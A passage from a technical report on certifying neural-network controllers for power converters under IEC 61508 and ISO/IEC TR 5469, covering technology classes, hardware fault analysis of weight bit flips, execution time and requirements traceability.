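The row can also be read more narrowly, so that it does not cover learned controllers at all. Its neighbours in Table A.2 include fault detection, error-detecting codes, retrying a failed operation, returning to an earlier good state and graceful degradation, which are all ways for a program to deal with faults while it runs. Among these, "artificial intelligence – fault correction" most naturally means an AI that diagnoses a fault in the system and decides how to repair it. The description of the technique in Part 7, part of which Analog Devices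 quotes, fits this reading. It describes AI as supporting "supervisory actions" in the diverse channels of a system, a task separate from the main function.

A drive might use one network to detect that a current sensor has drifted and substitute an estimate of the current, and another to compute duty cycles from healthy measurements. The row covers the first network on either reading because it corrects a fault, but on the narrow reading it doesn't apply to the second, which corrects none.

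The narrow reading has no prominent advocate, but the ISO/IEC report TR 5469 fits it better than the strict one. The report goes through Table A.2 row by row and applies most of the other techniques to AI. For the AI row, it says only that the requirement is under review for future editions. It also describes a route for AI that makes safety decisions automatically, with no upper limit on the SIL. If the row were understood to rule out that route from SIL 2 upwards, the report would be unlikely to say so little about it. However, the report also says that some international standards explicitly forbid AI, without naming any.

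The narrow reading fits the table's wording better. Fault correction takes place in conditions that nobody foresaw or tested, whereas a frozen controller works in a declared operating region. This difference weakens the counterargument that a committee unwilling to trust AI to correct a fault would not have trusted it with the whole function. The Analog Devices post cites complexity and non-determinism as reasons, but a frozen network can be fully deterministic, which leaves only complexity as an objection.

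The narrow reading helps manufacturers less than they might hope. Even if this row does not apply to a network, they must still use the other techniques that Part 3 requires at the network's SIL, and those are the main difficulty.

### The row on dynamic reconfiguration

The next row, "Dynamic reconfiguration", has the same grades, and engineers sometimes cite it against neural networks too. Part 7 describes the technique as a way to keep a system working after some of its hardware fails, by having the software detect the failure and move its functions to the remaining hardware. On that reading, the row is about computers with spare processors, whatever software they run.

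The ISO/IEC report extends the term "dynamic reconfiguration" to cover learning. The term applies to a robot that changes its own weights from experience, whereas regular updates go through a managed process. The extension is reasonable because, as with other dynamic reconfiguration, nobody has assessed the program in the form that runs after the change.

The row does not cover a frozen network under either interpretation, but under the ISO/IEC one it does cover a network that keeps training in service. The case is less clear if a drive stores a second set of weights and loads it when one motor phase fails, so that the motor can keep running on the other two. Both sets are frozen and the manufacturer can test both, but the drive still rearranges its software in response to a hardware fault, which is close to the original meaning of the row. The designer should expect to justify the switch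 separately from the networks.

### Technology classes I to III

TR 5469 assigns an element to one of three technology classes based on whether methods exist to show that it has the properties its safety function needs, rather than on whether it is AI.

In class I, existing functional safety standards are enough to develop and review the element. In class II, they are not enough by themselves, but engineers can identify additional requirements and methods that cover what the standards lack. In class III, the standards are not enough and no known methods cover what they lack.

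The ISO/IEC report combines the classes with its usage levels, which grade how closely the AI bears on a safety function:

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, B1, B2, C | Existing standards | Existing standards plus an additional set of requirements | No adequate set of methods known |
| D | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards |

The original table has a separate row for each level from A1 to C, but all five rows have the same entries. An element that makes safety decisions and an element that only affects the demand rate on a trip both need "an appropriate set of requirements", and engineers have to work out how the two sets differ. The table also has no column for the SIL, so a class II network gets the same entry for a SIL 1 function as for a SIL 3 function, although the evidence for SIL 3 surely has to be much stronger.

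Each element of a product is classified separately, so one controller can contain elements of different classes. The code that does the arithmetic falls into class I, while the trained model is more likely to fall into class II or III.

To build the additional set for a class II element, engineers first list the properties the element needs. They consider each property at three stages: acquiring data, training, and computing outputs. For each relevant stage, they choose methods and the criteria for accepting the results. In one of the report's examples, a warehouse robot stops when something gets too close. A network turns camera images into a map of distances, and conventional software checks the map and stops the motor. Only the network and its map need the additional set. Under "verifiability", the engineers must define a correct output, the range of inputs to test, and a rule for deciding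 when they have tested enough.

ISO/IEC puts this network in class II because engineers can name methods for every property on the list, but the example has no figures showing that the methods would reduce the risk to any particular SIL. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, a comment on the report, Ladkin (2024) calls it an open question how to verify and validate machine-learning subsystems in safety-critical applications. KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety in standards work, gives one reason in *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, written about a draft of the report. KAN points out that a deep learning system is too complex to describe in full, which makes a full evaluation difficult.

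### Part 3, technique by technique

Annex A of TR 5469 goes through the tables of Part 3 and comments on how each technique applies to AI. The comments separate the code, which would be the same for any application, from the model, which depends on the application. In a converter, the code is the inference code that runs the trained network, and the model is the network's weights. The right-hand column below applies the comments to the small network from the first section, which has six inputs and 1,313 weights.

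| Technique | Verdict in Annex A | In a converter |
|---|---|---|
| Error-detecting codes | Applies | A checksum over the five kilobytes of weights |
| Guaranteed maximum cycle time | Applies | A fixed number of multiplications within 100 microseconds |
| Static resource allocation | Applies | Memory of fixed size for every layer |
| Configuration management | Applies | One version number for the weights, the training data and the training program |
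| Black-box and boundary tests | Apply | Tests at the edges of the operating region |
| Language subsets, coding standards | Apply to the code, very difficult for the model | Reviewers can check the loops, but a list of weights has no grammar to check |
| Structural test coverage, static analysis | Apply to the code, but reveal less than usual | A single test can cover all of the code |
| Limits on module size and complexity | Need new measures | Count units, connections and layers, not lines of code |
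| Certified tools | Hard for training, possible for conversion into running code | A certified compiler, but off-the-shelf training software |
| Tracing requirements forward | Sometimes hard, because the requirement is hard to define | Possible for a current limit, not for each duty cycle |
| Formal proof | Possible in part, hardly for a whole application | Possible for some limits on the output |
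| Stateless design | Not appropriate | Most feedforward networks already have it |

The techniques that carry over unchanged cover storing, running and versioning the network. A frozen network often does better on these than conventional control software, because its memory use is fixed and its running time is steady.

Test coverage formally applies to trained networks but achieves very little. In a conventional program, each "if" separates two cases that the programmer had in mind, so testing both branches checks both cases. The small network's inference code is about twenty lines long and consists of a few nested loops and one instruction that replaces negative sums with zero. If some units come out positive and others negative, a single run executes every line and takes both branches. The developer can then correctly report 100 per cent statement and branch coverage after trying one of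 the 5 × 10²¹ possible combinations of sensor readings, although the test has checked almost nothing about the control law.

Coding standards have the same problem. They forbid constructions that programmers often get wrong, such as careless use of pointers or automatic conversion between number types. The loops in the network's code can comply with these rules, but a wrong weight is still a valid number, so no rule about the language will reveal it.

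How hard it is to trace requirements depends on the application. The ISO/IEC example of a hard case is a requirement to detect all pedestrians, because someone must first decide whether, say, a person in a wheelchair counts as a pedestrian. The annex also mentions standards for protective sensors that avoid this difficulty by breaking person detection down into measurable functions, such as a number of measurement samples that must return a value within a stated tolerance. These functions apply to any technology.

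Converter limits already have that form. An engineer can trace "the current never exceeds 30 A" forward to a limit on the network's output and to a set of tests, but not to particular weights in the network. Each weight contributes a little to every requirement, so nobody can tell a reviewer what a given weight is for.

According to the annex, formal proof is doubtful because the executable code is so large that only portions of it can be analyzed. This objection is fair for a camera network with millions of weights, but not for a small converter network of five kilobytes, where the harder part is choosing what to prove.

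According to a note at the start of Annex A, all of these verdicts apply only to class I elements, while Annex B, which contains the examples, covers class II. "Applicable" in Annex A therefore does not mean that a technique is sufficient for a class II network. A manufacturer that wants to rely on Annex A for its weights must first show that they belong in class I. Yet several comments in the annex concern deep neural networks, which the report elsewhere considers more likely to be class II or III. One way to reconcile the two is to read "very difficult for the model" as a sign that the model is not in class I.

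### Stateless design

The oddest ISO/IEC comment in the annex is that stateless design is "not appropriate for AI technology elements". The annex gives no reason. A stateless program computes its output from the present input alone, which makes it easier to test because the tester does not have to bring it into a particular internal condition first. The full name of the technique, "stateless software design (or limited state design)", also allows a small, controlled amount of memory of earlier inputs.

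This is wrong for a frozen feedforward network, which computes π(*x*) from the current measurements *x* and does not store them. Its weights are constants, like the gains of a PI controller, and it has less state than that controller, whose integral term carries the sum of all past errors. The comment makes sense for networks with internal memory and for systems that go on learning, where the weights are a changing state.

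There may still be a good engineering reason to give the controller some state. With a load of 10 A and a coil resistance of 0.05 Ω, the 48 V converter loses 0.5 V in the coil, so the duty cycle has to be 12.5 ÷ 48 = 0.260 instead of 0.250. A network that measures the load current can learn this correction. When the coil heats up by 100 °C, its resistance rises to about 0.07 Ω and the loss to 0.7 V. The network has no temperature sensor, so it can detect the extra 0.2 V only as an error in the output voltage. It can react to the error, but some of it will remain, because a stateless controller responds to a lasting error the same way as to a momentary one.

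Designers usually deal with this by adding up the error outside the network and feeding in the sum as an extra input. This is limited state design, because the controller's only state is then one number, which an ordinary program can store, limit and reset. A manufacturer can reasonably claim credit for the technique despite the annex, which is only informative, if the manufacturer explains where the state is and what bounds it.

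### The third edition and TS 22440

The third edition of IEC 61508 adopts the technology classes but leaves most of the content to ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification on functional safety and AI. In the draft of Part 1 that IEC put out for comment in 2025, the scope includes class I software, and class II software if the developer meets the additional requirements of TS 22440. The scope does not list class III software. According to a note, a SIL can apply to the hardware that runs software of any class. A microcontroller could therefore meet the hardware requirements for SIL 2 even if the network running on it has no route to systematic capability.

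The draft of Part 3 is less clear. Its scope, as published by IEC, states that the standard applies to class I and then names classes II and III without a verb, so a reader cannot tell whether the standard covers them. The two drafts also give different clause numbers for the class definitions. Part 1 is the safer guide because it contains the general requirements for the whole series. Under its wording, the standard applies to class II together with TS 22440 and does not apply to class III.

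IEC registered the final text of Part 3 on 1 June 2026, and voting on Parts 1 and 3 closed on 13 November. As of early December, neither has been published as a standard. National committees accept or reject a final draft as a whole, so if they approve these drafts, only editorial corrections can follow.

According to IEC's lists of changes, the final texts add little on AI. For Part 1, IEC lists a clarification of the scope on "artificial intelligence", with references to external guidance. IEC does not say there which classes the standard allows, so the 2025 draft remains the clearest evidence of that. None of the ten technical changes IEC lists for Part 3 mentions AI.

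Several of the ten will still affect learned controllers. One clarifies the use of formal methods throughout development and refers to a 2024 IEC specification on mathematical and logical techniques for establishing exact properties of software. Another adds requirements for offline support tools, which would ordinarily be read to include the program that trains the network. New requirements on regression testing will matter whenever a manufacturer retrains the network.

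The lists do not show whether the old AI row will be kept. TR 5469 recorded in 2024 that this row and the one on dynamic reconfiguration were under review. The contents pages of IEC's 2025 draft still include Table A.2, and IEC's list of changes to Part 7, which describes the techniques, does not mention AI. A manufacturer planning a product for 2027 should not assume that the row has been removed.

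TS 22440 is further behind. ISO/IEC registered its first part, which contains the requirements, as a project in May 2024. That part's published scope covers AI inside a safety function, conventional protection around an AI system, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. ISO/IEC intends it for use with the applicable functional safety standards. BSI, the British standards body, describes the specification as applicable to all types of AI, with specific details on machine learning. The latest step ISO/IEC records for any part is the close, on 11 April 2026, of a committee-draft vote on the third part, a collection of examples. A committee draft normally needs at least one more vote before publication.

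If the third edition appears in early 2027, as the 61508 Association expects, it may therefore allow class II software provided that developers comply with TS 22440, which is not yet finished. A manufacturer could agree with its assessor to work from a draft and accept the risk that the requirements change. Otherwise it would have to wait, keep the network out of the safety function or show that the network belongs in class I.

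### Which class a converter network belongs to

The case for class I is strongest for very small networks. According to the ISO/IEC report, engineers can treat learned parameters as class I if they analyse and verify them after training and apply validated engineering knowledge to the result. A network with two inputs (voltage error and coil current), four hidden units and one output has 17 parameters. Each hidden unit switches on or off along a straight line in the plane of the two inputs, so the four units divide the plane into at most 11 regions. Within each region, the duty cycle is a linear formula with one gain for the voltage error and one for the current.

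An engineer can print all 11 formulas, check the gains in each and see what happens at the boundaries between them. The manufacturer could also discard the network and ship the formulas as a table. Training would then be a way of finding gains, and the table would need no methods beyond those used for a conventional controller.

This approach is practical only for small networks. A network with three inputs and eight hidden units can have 93 regions, which a patient reviewer might still get through. The network with 1,313 weights could have a trillion regions, far too many for anyone to review.

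For the larger network, the argument for class I has to rest on formal proof. Part 3 already lists this as a technique, so if a tool proves that the current limit holds throughout the operating region, a manufacturer could argue that it has analysed and verified the weights by existing means. But the proof verifies only that limit and does not make the rest of the control law readable.

The weakest of the three arguments a manufacturer might make is that the weights are configuration data, based on the informative annex on data-driven systems in the draft of Part 3. It is weak because nobody knows what each of the 1,313 weights does in the way that a person configuring a drive knows what each setting does.

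Class II is the better place for the larger network. The report's two worked examples, the warehouse robot and a car that looks for pedestrians, both put camera networks in class II, at the most demanding usage level. A converter network is easier on almost every property that those examples consider:

| Property | Camera network | Converter network |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | What does a pedestrian look like in an image? | What are the limits on current, voltage and switch-off time? |
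| Domain shift | Do the surroundings differ from those in training? | Is a measured quantity outside the operating region? |
| Robustness | Can a small change in the image alter the result? | How far can the duty cycle move within the sensors' error? |
| Verifiability | What is the correct output for this image? | Is the output within two per cent of the baseline controller's? |
| Interpretability | Do people understand how the network reached its result? | The same question, with no easier answer |

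Domain shift is harder than its table row makes it look, because a capacitor can age without any measured quantity leaving its range. For the other rows, except interpretability, engineers can at least state the question in numbers and say what would count as an answer. If methods exist for the camera networks, they should probably exist for converter controllers too.

An assessor can still argue for class III, and the argument succeeds if the network's only reference is its reward and the safety function depends on the exact duty cycle, because no one can then say which outputs are wrong. TR 5469 warns that a vague specification can undermine even the definition of a tolerable level of safety. The manufacturer can move such a network towards class II by writing down limits that do not depend on the reward and restricting the safety claim to them.

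A network's class also depends on the SIL of its function, although the classification table leaves this out. Suppose a network imitates a baseline controller and also has to keep the motor current below a fixed limit as a SIL 1 function. Proof of the limit, comparison with the baseline and tests on the real converter are plausible additional requirements, so the network belongs in class II. Now suppose the same network, with the same 1,313 weights, is the only thing that keeps a DC link stable, as a SIL 3 function. The manufacturer would have to show that millions of successive outputs never build up a dangerous oscillation, even when the capacitors have aged. Until someone can identify methods that show this with the confidence SIL 3 requires, the network belongs in class III for that function.

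## Analysing hardware faults and execution time

A network of any technology class runs on a processor that can fail or run late. Part 2 of IEC 61508 deals with random hardware failures, and most of its method is the same for learned controllers and PI controllers. Engineers add up the parts' failure rates, calculate the share of failures that the equipment detects in time, and determine the highest SIL the hardware can support. The network's weights complicate this analysis because it is hard to tell whether a single corrupted weight is dangerous.

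### From failure rates to a SIL

The usual method is failure modes, effects and diagnostic analysis (FMEDA). Engineers first list every part that the safety function uses and give each one a failure rate in FIT, the number of failures in 10⁹ hours. The rates mostly come from handbooks. Rajaram's *Understanding Functional Safety FIT Base Failure Rate Estimates* describes how a chip maker takes a reference rate, such as 12 FIT for an amplifier chip at 55 °C, and multiplies it by factors for temperature, voltage, current and hours of use. The result applies to the middle of a part's life and leaves out early failures and wear-out.

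Next, the analysts split each part's failure rate among the ways the part can fail and decide what each failure does. For example, a converter may use two resistors in series to scale down its output voltage for the controller to measure. If the upper resistor breaks, the reading drops to zero and the controller raises the output, which is dangerous. If the lower one breaks, the reading jumps and the controller cuts the output, which is safe. Theory does not always settle what a failure does. *Failure Modes, Effects and Diagnostic Analysis* (Schulze and Aschenbrenner, 2024) describes a commercial driver for solenoid valves for which the analysts, in such cases, introduced the fault into the part and observed the effect on the whole device.

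Nobody can analyse a microcontroller transistor by transistor in this way. According to Analog Devices' *50% Safe*, IEC 61508-2 accepts the approximation that half of a complex part's failures are safe and half are dangerous, although some practitioners now reject it. Texas Instruments is stricter and by default counts every permanent fault as dangerous.

The engineers then estimate the diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous failures that built-in checks detect. Lundteigen explains that a detected failure earns credit only if someone resolves it well within the time available, or if the detection forces the equipment into its safe state. The solenoid driver may need a minute to find a fault, so Schulze and Aschenbrenner allow at most one demand every 6,000 seconds in high-demand mode. A converter usually has far less time. In the braking example, the DC link rose from 600 V to 800 V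 in 28 milliseconds.

With λS for the rate of safe failures, λDD for dangerous detected ones and λDU for dangerous undetected ones, the safe failure fraction (SFF) is

SFF = (λS + λDD) ÷ (λS + λDD + λDU)

The last input is the hardware fault tolerance, the number of dangerous faults that the hardware can survive. A single channel has a tolerance of 0. Two channels, either of which can reach the safe state alone, have a tolerance of 1. IEC 61508-2 combines the two figures in a table that limits the SIL. The version for complex parts, which include practically every processor, is as follows:

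| Safe failure fraction | Tolerance 0 | Tolerance 1 | Tolerance 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| under 60% | not allowed | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |
| 60% to under 90% | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
| 90% to under 99% | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
| 99% or more | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 4 |

For machinery, IEC's 2008 correction to IEC 62061 gives the same limits but stops at SIL 3. Lundteigen says these limits exist because the industry does not fully trust calculated failure rates and wants to guard against optimistic ones.

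A single-channel controller might have a total failure rate of 500 FIT, of which 250 FIT is dangerous. If the diagnostics detect 90 per cent of the dangerous failures, 25 FIT remains undetected. This gives a PFH of 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, which is within the range for SIL 3. But the safe failure fraction is 475 ÷ 500 = 95 per cent, and the table limits a single channel with that fraction to SIL 2. To reach SIL 3 without a second channel, the designer would have to raise the diagnostic coverage from 90 to 98 per cent.

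The SIL 2 result is less secure than it looks because the figures behind it depend on expert estimates of failure modes and coverage, whose uncertainty often goes unquantified (Armato, Kehl and Fischer, 2026, *Quantifying Uncertainty in FMEDA Safety Metrics*). Here the cap would still be SIL 2 if the coverage were 80 per cent, but it would fall to SIL 1 at 75 per cent. If the designer adopts the Texas Instruments default for the whole 500 FIT, the safe failure fraction is exactly 90 per cent, which leaves no margin.

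A second route through the standard, Route 2H, replaces the table with simpler rules for manufacturers that have extensive field data. The solenoid driver, which uses this route, has a safe failure fraction of 85 per cent, since 56 of its 376 FIT are undetected. The table would limit it to SIL 1, but Route 2H allows SIL 2 for rare demands. Route 2H is little help to a single-channel converter, because for frequent demands it requires a fault tolerance of 1 even at SIL 2.

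### Adding the weights

Suppose the same controller runs a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of 50 units and one output. The hidden layers have 150 and 2,550 weights and biases, and the output layer has 51, for a total of 2,751. At 32 bits each, they fill 88,032 bits of memory.

Those bits can flip without any lasting damage to the chip. These soft errors come mainly from alpha particles emitted by the packaging and from cosmic-ray neutrons. Analog Devices' *Soft errors hard facts* explains that restarting the chip clears them, but that they can outnumber permanent faults by a factor of a thousand in a part with a lot of memory. They count towards the PFH just as permanent failures do. A flipped weight is therefore a random hardware failure, whereas a weight that was trained incorrectly is a systematic one.

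At 1,000 FIT per megabit, storing the weights in unprotected memory adds 88 FIT. If every bit flip is dangerous and goes undetected, the undetected rate rises from 25 to 113 FIT, and the PFH moves from the SIL 3 range into the SIL 2 range. The safe failure fraction falls to 475 ÷ 588 = 81 per cent, which caps the controller at SIL 1. Error-correcting memory with 99 per cent coverage leaves less than 1 FIT of the 88 undetected, which raises the safe failure fraction to 95.6 per cent and the cap to SIL 2.

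Under ISO's draft of ISO 13849-2, a machinery standard, designers should use the chip maker's own data first, then published projections for that generation of chips, and the generic figure of 1,000 FIT per megabit only as a last option. The generic figure suits older memory. Tezzaron Semiconductor's *Soft Errors in Electronic Memory* (2004) described 1,000 to 5,000 FIT per megabit as reasonable at the time. AMD's *SEU and Soft Error Rate Measurements* shows that measured rates for the memory blocks in its programmable chips fall steeply as transistors shrink. But on its customer forum, Infineon (2019) gave 9,000 FIT per megabit for one microcontroller.

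| Source of the rate | FIT per megabit | Added by the weights | Safe failure fraction | Cap, one channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infineon, one microcontroller | 9,000 | 792 FIT | 36.8% | not allowed |
| Generic fallback | 1,000 | 88 FIT | 80.8% | SIL 1 |
| AMD, 65 nm | 692 | 61 FIT | 84.7% | SIL 1 |
| AMD, 28 nm (higher of two) | 72 | 6.3 FIT | 93.8% | SIL 2 |
| AMD, 16 nm | 15 | 1.3 FIT | 94.7% | SIL 2 |

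The cap changes at about 315 FIT per megabit. On a recent chip, the controller can therefore keep its SIL 2 with this network in unprotected memory, even if every flip is assumed to be dangerous. A manufacturer who relies on the fallback would add protection that the hardware may not need. But motor drives often use older, cheaper microcontrollers, and on those the controller can easily lose its SIL 2 if the network's memory is unprotected.

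Two design choices reduce the problem. The first is to keep the weights in flash memory, which holds its contents without power. Flash is usually less susceptible, and the worked example in the ISO draft treats it as unaffected. This works only if the program does not copy the weights into working memory at start-up for speed. The second is to store each weight in 8 bits and keep only the 101 biases at 32 bits. That cuts the total to 24,432 bits, or 24 FIT at the generic rate, and the safe failure fraction stays just above 90 per cent. Rounding the weights changes the control law, so any proof or test has to use the rounded network.

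### The effect of one flipped bit

All of these figures assume that every flip is dangerous. That is too pessimistic, but a better figure is hard to justify. A 32-bit number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits that set its size, and 23 fraction bits that set its precise value. For a weight of 0.5, the possible results of a single flip range from negligible to absurd:

| Flipped bit | New value of the weight |
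|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.50000006 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | about 3 × 10⁻²⁰, practically zero |
| Highest exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

Experiments on larger networks show the same pattern. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) reviews earlier work in which Li and colleagues found that flips in the high exponent bits cause disproportionately large errors, and Hong and colleagues made networks' output nearly random with a single flip. ISO/IEC, however, cites research showing that deep networks are not very vulnerable to soft errors. Both findings can hold if most flips have almost no effect and a few cause severe errors. The low average vulnerability also transfers poorly from image classifiers to converters. A classifier reports only the highest of several scores, and a small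 error rarely changes which score is highest. In a converter, the network outputs the duty cycle itself, so the feedback loop has to correct small errors, which it generally can.

A weight made huge by a flipped bit may have no effect for weeks, because the network multiplies it by zero while the unit that feeds it is off. When the load changes and the unit switches on, the duty cycle may jump to 1, which in the 48 V converter sent the output towards a peak of 84 V. An open resistor has much the same effect at every load, so an engineer can put it in one category, but the flipped weight is harmless at one operating point and dangerous at another. The cautious rule is to classify the weight fault as dangerous if it breaks a limit anywhere in the operating region.

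The safe failure fraction also depends on how harmless bit flips are counted. Schulze and Aschenbrenner count a failure with no effect as safe, while Lundteigen leaves such failures out of the calculation. Each of the 32 bit positions contributes 2.75 FIT at the generic rate. If the sign and exponent bits are dangerous and the fraction bits harmless, the safe failure fraction is 91.5 per cent under the first rule and 90.5 per cent under the second, so the cap is SIL 2 either way. The three highest fraction bits can each change a weight by more than a tenth. If they are dangerous too, the results become 90.1 and 89.1 per cent, and the cap is SIL 2 under the first rule but SIL 1 under the second. The manufacturer should agree the rule with the assessor before doing the calculation, and Lundteigen's is the safer one to plan for.

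One kind of bit flip can get past a software limit. In a weight between 1 and 2, flipping the highest exponent bit usually produces the value "not a number", which spreads through the rest of the arithmetic. Any comparison with this value comes out false, so a line such as "if the duty cycle is above 0.8, set it to 0.8" leaves it in place. A safer test accepts the output only if it lies between 0 and 0.8, and opens the switches otherwise.

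### Measuring the dangerous share

Engineers can replace these guesses with fault injection, deliberately flipping bits and recording what happens. Large networks have too many bits to test them all, so recent methods focus on choosing a good sample. *TreeFI* (2026) groups weights, and the intermediate values computed from them, into ranges within which a flip changes the number by a similar amount. It counts how often each range occurs, distributes the injections accordingly and combines the results into a failure rate. The grouping makes sense because the same flip can have opposite effects on different values. For example, flipping the highest exponent bit makes a weight of 0.5 enormous but makes a weight of 3 almost zero.

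A converter network is small enough that engineers hardly need to sample its bits for fault testing. Flipping each of the 88,032 bits in 10,000 operating states takes 880 million evaluations. At 53 microseconds per evaluation, one microcontroller finishes in 13 hours, and a desktop computer is much faster. The engineer can then report the share of flips that are dangerous in those states, with no sampling error over the bits. A flipped weight stays flipped and affects every later cycle, so the tests also need to cover consecutive cycles. Simulating 1,000 cycles from each of 100 starting states takes ten times as many evaluations, which is still practical.

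*SPINE* (2026) tests networks with rounded weights on the real processor. A debugger flips more and more bits of the weights in memory, without changing the program, until the network gives a wrong prediction. The resulting profile shows how many flips each layer tolerated and which bit positions were most often involved. For a converter, the test engineer has to replace "wrong prediction" with a physical failure criterion, such as a current above 30 A.

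But the first flip matters more than accumulated flips, because at 88 FIT one drive has a flip about once in 1,300 years and will almost never have two at once. A manufacturer with 100,000 drives running continuously should expect about 77 single flips a year.

The measured dangerous share applies only to the set of weights tested. Retraining changes the weights and the effect of each bit flip, so the manufacturer has to repeat the fault injection even though the hardware is the same. ISO/IEC also mentions training that simulates hardware errors to make a network more tolerant of them. The manufacturer can count this benefit in the FMEDA only if the injection results show a lower dangerous share.

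### Checks while the converter runs

Many established memory tests do not detect soft errors. According to the ISO draft, tests that write patterns into memory and read them back are ineffective, as are processor self-tests run offline. These tests look for damaged cells, but a soft error leaves the cell intact. Parity and error-correcting codes can detect soft errors, provided that the program keeps reading the memory. According to Analog Devices, a parity bit detects one flipped bit in a word but misses two, while an error-correcting code repairs a single flip without interrupting the program and typically detects two.

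If the chip has neither, the program can compute a checksum over the weights and compare it with a stored value. This works well for frozen weights because any change is an error. The 2,751 values fill 11,004 bytes. At an assumed ten clock cycles per byte, a 200 MHz processor that spends a tenth of its time on the task completes a pass in 5.5 milliseconds. In that time the braking motor of the earlier example returns 27.5 J to the DC link, well short of the 140 J needed to raise the link to 800 V. The check can earn full credit for that hazard if the program then puts the converter into its safe state. A background check that takes a full second can't earn this credit because the link would reach 800 V before the check finished.

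A checksum shows that the stored weights are intact but does not test the arithmetic. To test it, the program can run the network on a stored "golden" input and compare the result with a stored answer. A frozen network should reproduce the answer to the last bit, so the comparison needs no tolerance. A corrupted weight leaving a switched-off unit does not affect the answer, so the engineers need a set of golden inputs that together switch on every unit at least once. Even then, the test catches only faults that are still present when it next runs.

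To catch a momentary calculation error, the processor has to do the calculation twice, either by running the program twice in succession or by executing the same instructions on two cores in lockstep while a circuit compares their results. Neither method protects against a corrupted weight if both runs read it from the same memory, because both then produce the same wrong duty cycle. Lockstep cores therefore need error-correcting memory or a second copy of the weights. Lockstep raises diagnostic coverage but not fault tolerance, because a mismatch between two cores does not show which one is correct.

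Two complete channels raise the hardware fault tolerance to 1, at which even the unprotected network's 81 per cent is enough for SIL 2. The ISO draft rates identical channels as highly effective against soft errors, since a particle strikes only one place. This is a rare case in which running two copies of the same network helps, though it does not protect against a mistake in training.

Another option is to store three copies of a weight and use the majority value. *Efficient Triple Modular Redundancy for Reliability Enhancement of DNNs Using Explainable AI* (2025) saves memory by triplicating only the weights that an analysis identifies as critical. Three copies of all the weights in a converter network take only 33 kilobytes, so developers can skip that analysis and don't have to justify it to the assessor.

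Manufacturers will probably face closer questions about such checks because the third edition of IEC's Part 2 introduces requirements on diagnostic functions. This edition, which has reached the same stage as those of Parts 1 and 3, also moves the material on semiconductors into a separate Part 2-1.

### Worst-case execution time

A correct duty cycle that arrives late can be as harmful as a wrong one, so the designer also needs the worst-case execution time, which is the longest the program can take for any input on the given hardware. For a feedforward network, this can be found mostly by counting operations. The example network performs 100 + 2,500 + 50 = 2,650 multiplications, whatever the measurements are. At four clock cycles each, that is 10,600 cycles, or 106 microseconds at 100 MHz, which just misses a 100-microsecond deadline. At 200 MHz, the network takes 53 microseconds and meets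 the deadline.

The execution time of an MPC that optimises online is harder to bound because the number of steps its solver takes varies. That number tends to be highest when several limits apply at once, as in a sudden overload, which is when the converter can least tolerate a delay. Twenty limits can apply in 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations, and for some solvers the only general bound on the number of steps grows with the number of combinations. Other solvers have usable bounds. A designer can also stop any solver after a fixed number of steps, but must then show that an unfinished answer is still safe.

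The network's execution time is constant only if the programmer keeps it constant. Some libraries skip multiplications by zero to save time, which makes the duration depend on the input. Smooth activation functions may call routines whose running time varies, and some processors handle extremely small numbers much more slowly than other numbers. A small program can avoid all of these problems. If the network always takes 53 microseconds, a watchdog timer can treat a run of 45 or 60 microseconds as a fault.

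Sharing memory can make the network take longer than calculated. Suppose the weights are in slow memory behind a cache, a small fast memory that fetches eight weights at a time, and the rest of the control program has displaced them from the cache since the last control cycle. The processor then has to make 344 fetches. If each adds 20 clock cycles, the network takes 87 microseconds instead of 53 to do the same arithmetic. If a second core uses the same memory and doubles the delay, the network takes 122 microseconds and misses the deadline. A test with the second core idle would not reveal this.

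Designers can prevent this by placing the weights in fast memory reserved for one core, or giving each core fixed time slots for access. IEC 61508-3 lists such static synchronisation as a technique, and ISO/IEC considers it applicable to AI if the surrounding software manages it.

Accelerators, circuits that multiply many numbers at once, shorten the typical execution time but can make the longest execution time impossible to determine. Several programs may queue for the same accelerator, and the manufacturer's unpublished software may set the order in which they run. Engineers can then only measure execution times, and the longest time they measure may not be the longest possible. For a network of this size, an ordinary processor core with its own memory is usually the better choice.

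A circuit built solely for the network in a programmable chip has a fixed execution time, but it adds memory to the FMEDA because these chips store their wiring in memory cells that can also flip. AMD measured 74 FIT per megabit for this configuration memory in one 28 nm family, and estimates that typically 5%, and at most 10%, of flips disturb the function. A chip with ten megabits of it would therefore add 37 to 74 FIT. If all of those faults were dangerous and undetected, either figure would lower the example controller's cap to SIL 1, even without counting flips in the network's weights.

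## Writing the specification and controlling the training

A checksum protects the weights from undetected corruption, whether or not they were trained well. Their quality depends on what the engineers specified and how they ran the training. Under IEC 61508-3, this work starts with a written requirement, followed by a design and then code.

### From the requirement to the code

The CASS Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010* (2023), a guide for assessors, says each software safety requirement should be precise, unambiguous, testable and feasible. Structured plain language may be enough at SIL 1 and 2, but the guide highly recommends semi-formal notation at SIL 3 and formal methods at SIL 4. At every phase, an assessor should be able to trace any piece of code, design or test back to a requirement.

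Suppose the coil current in the 48 V converter must never exceed 30 A. A programmer can write a line that sets the duty cycle to 0 whenever the measured current reaches 20 A, and a reviewer can trace the requirement to that line and back again. A network may behave the same way at 20 A, but no weight or group of weights corresponds to that line. All 1,313 weights help produce the behaviour, and they also regulate the voltage.

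Repairs are just as hard to isolate. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 points out that engineers usually design measures against different risks so that the measures don't interfere with each other and can be verified separately. With a network, training data added to reduce one risk can change how the network handles the others. An engineer who retrains it to fix an overcurrent problem therefore also has to recheck the voltage regulation.

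Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, argue that engineers usually cannot break system requirements down to the level of a network. They work instead from example data, which specify the correct output at certain points and leave the rest open. Even a complete specification would not be enough, because training does not guarantee that the network meets it. Clavière and colleagues therefore propose proving the safety of the whole closed loop.

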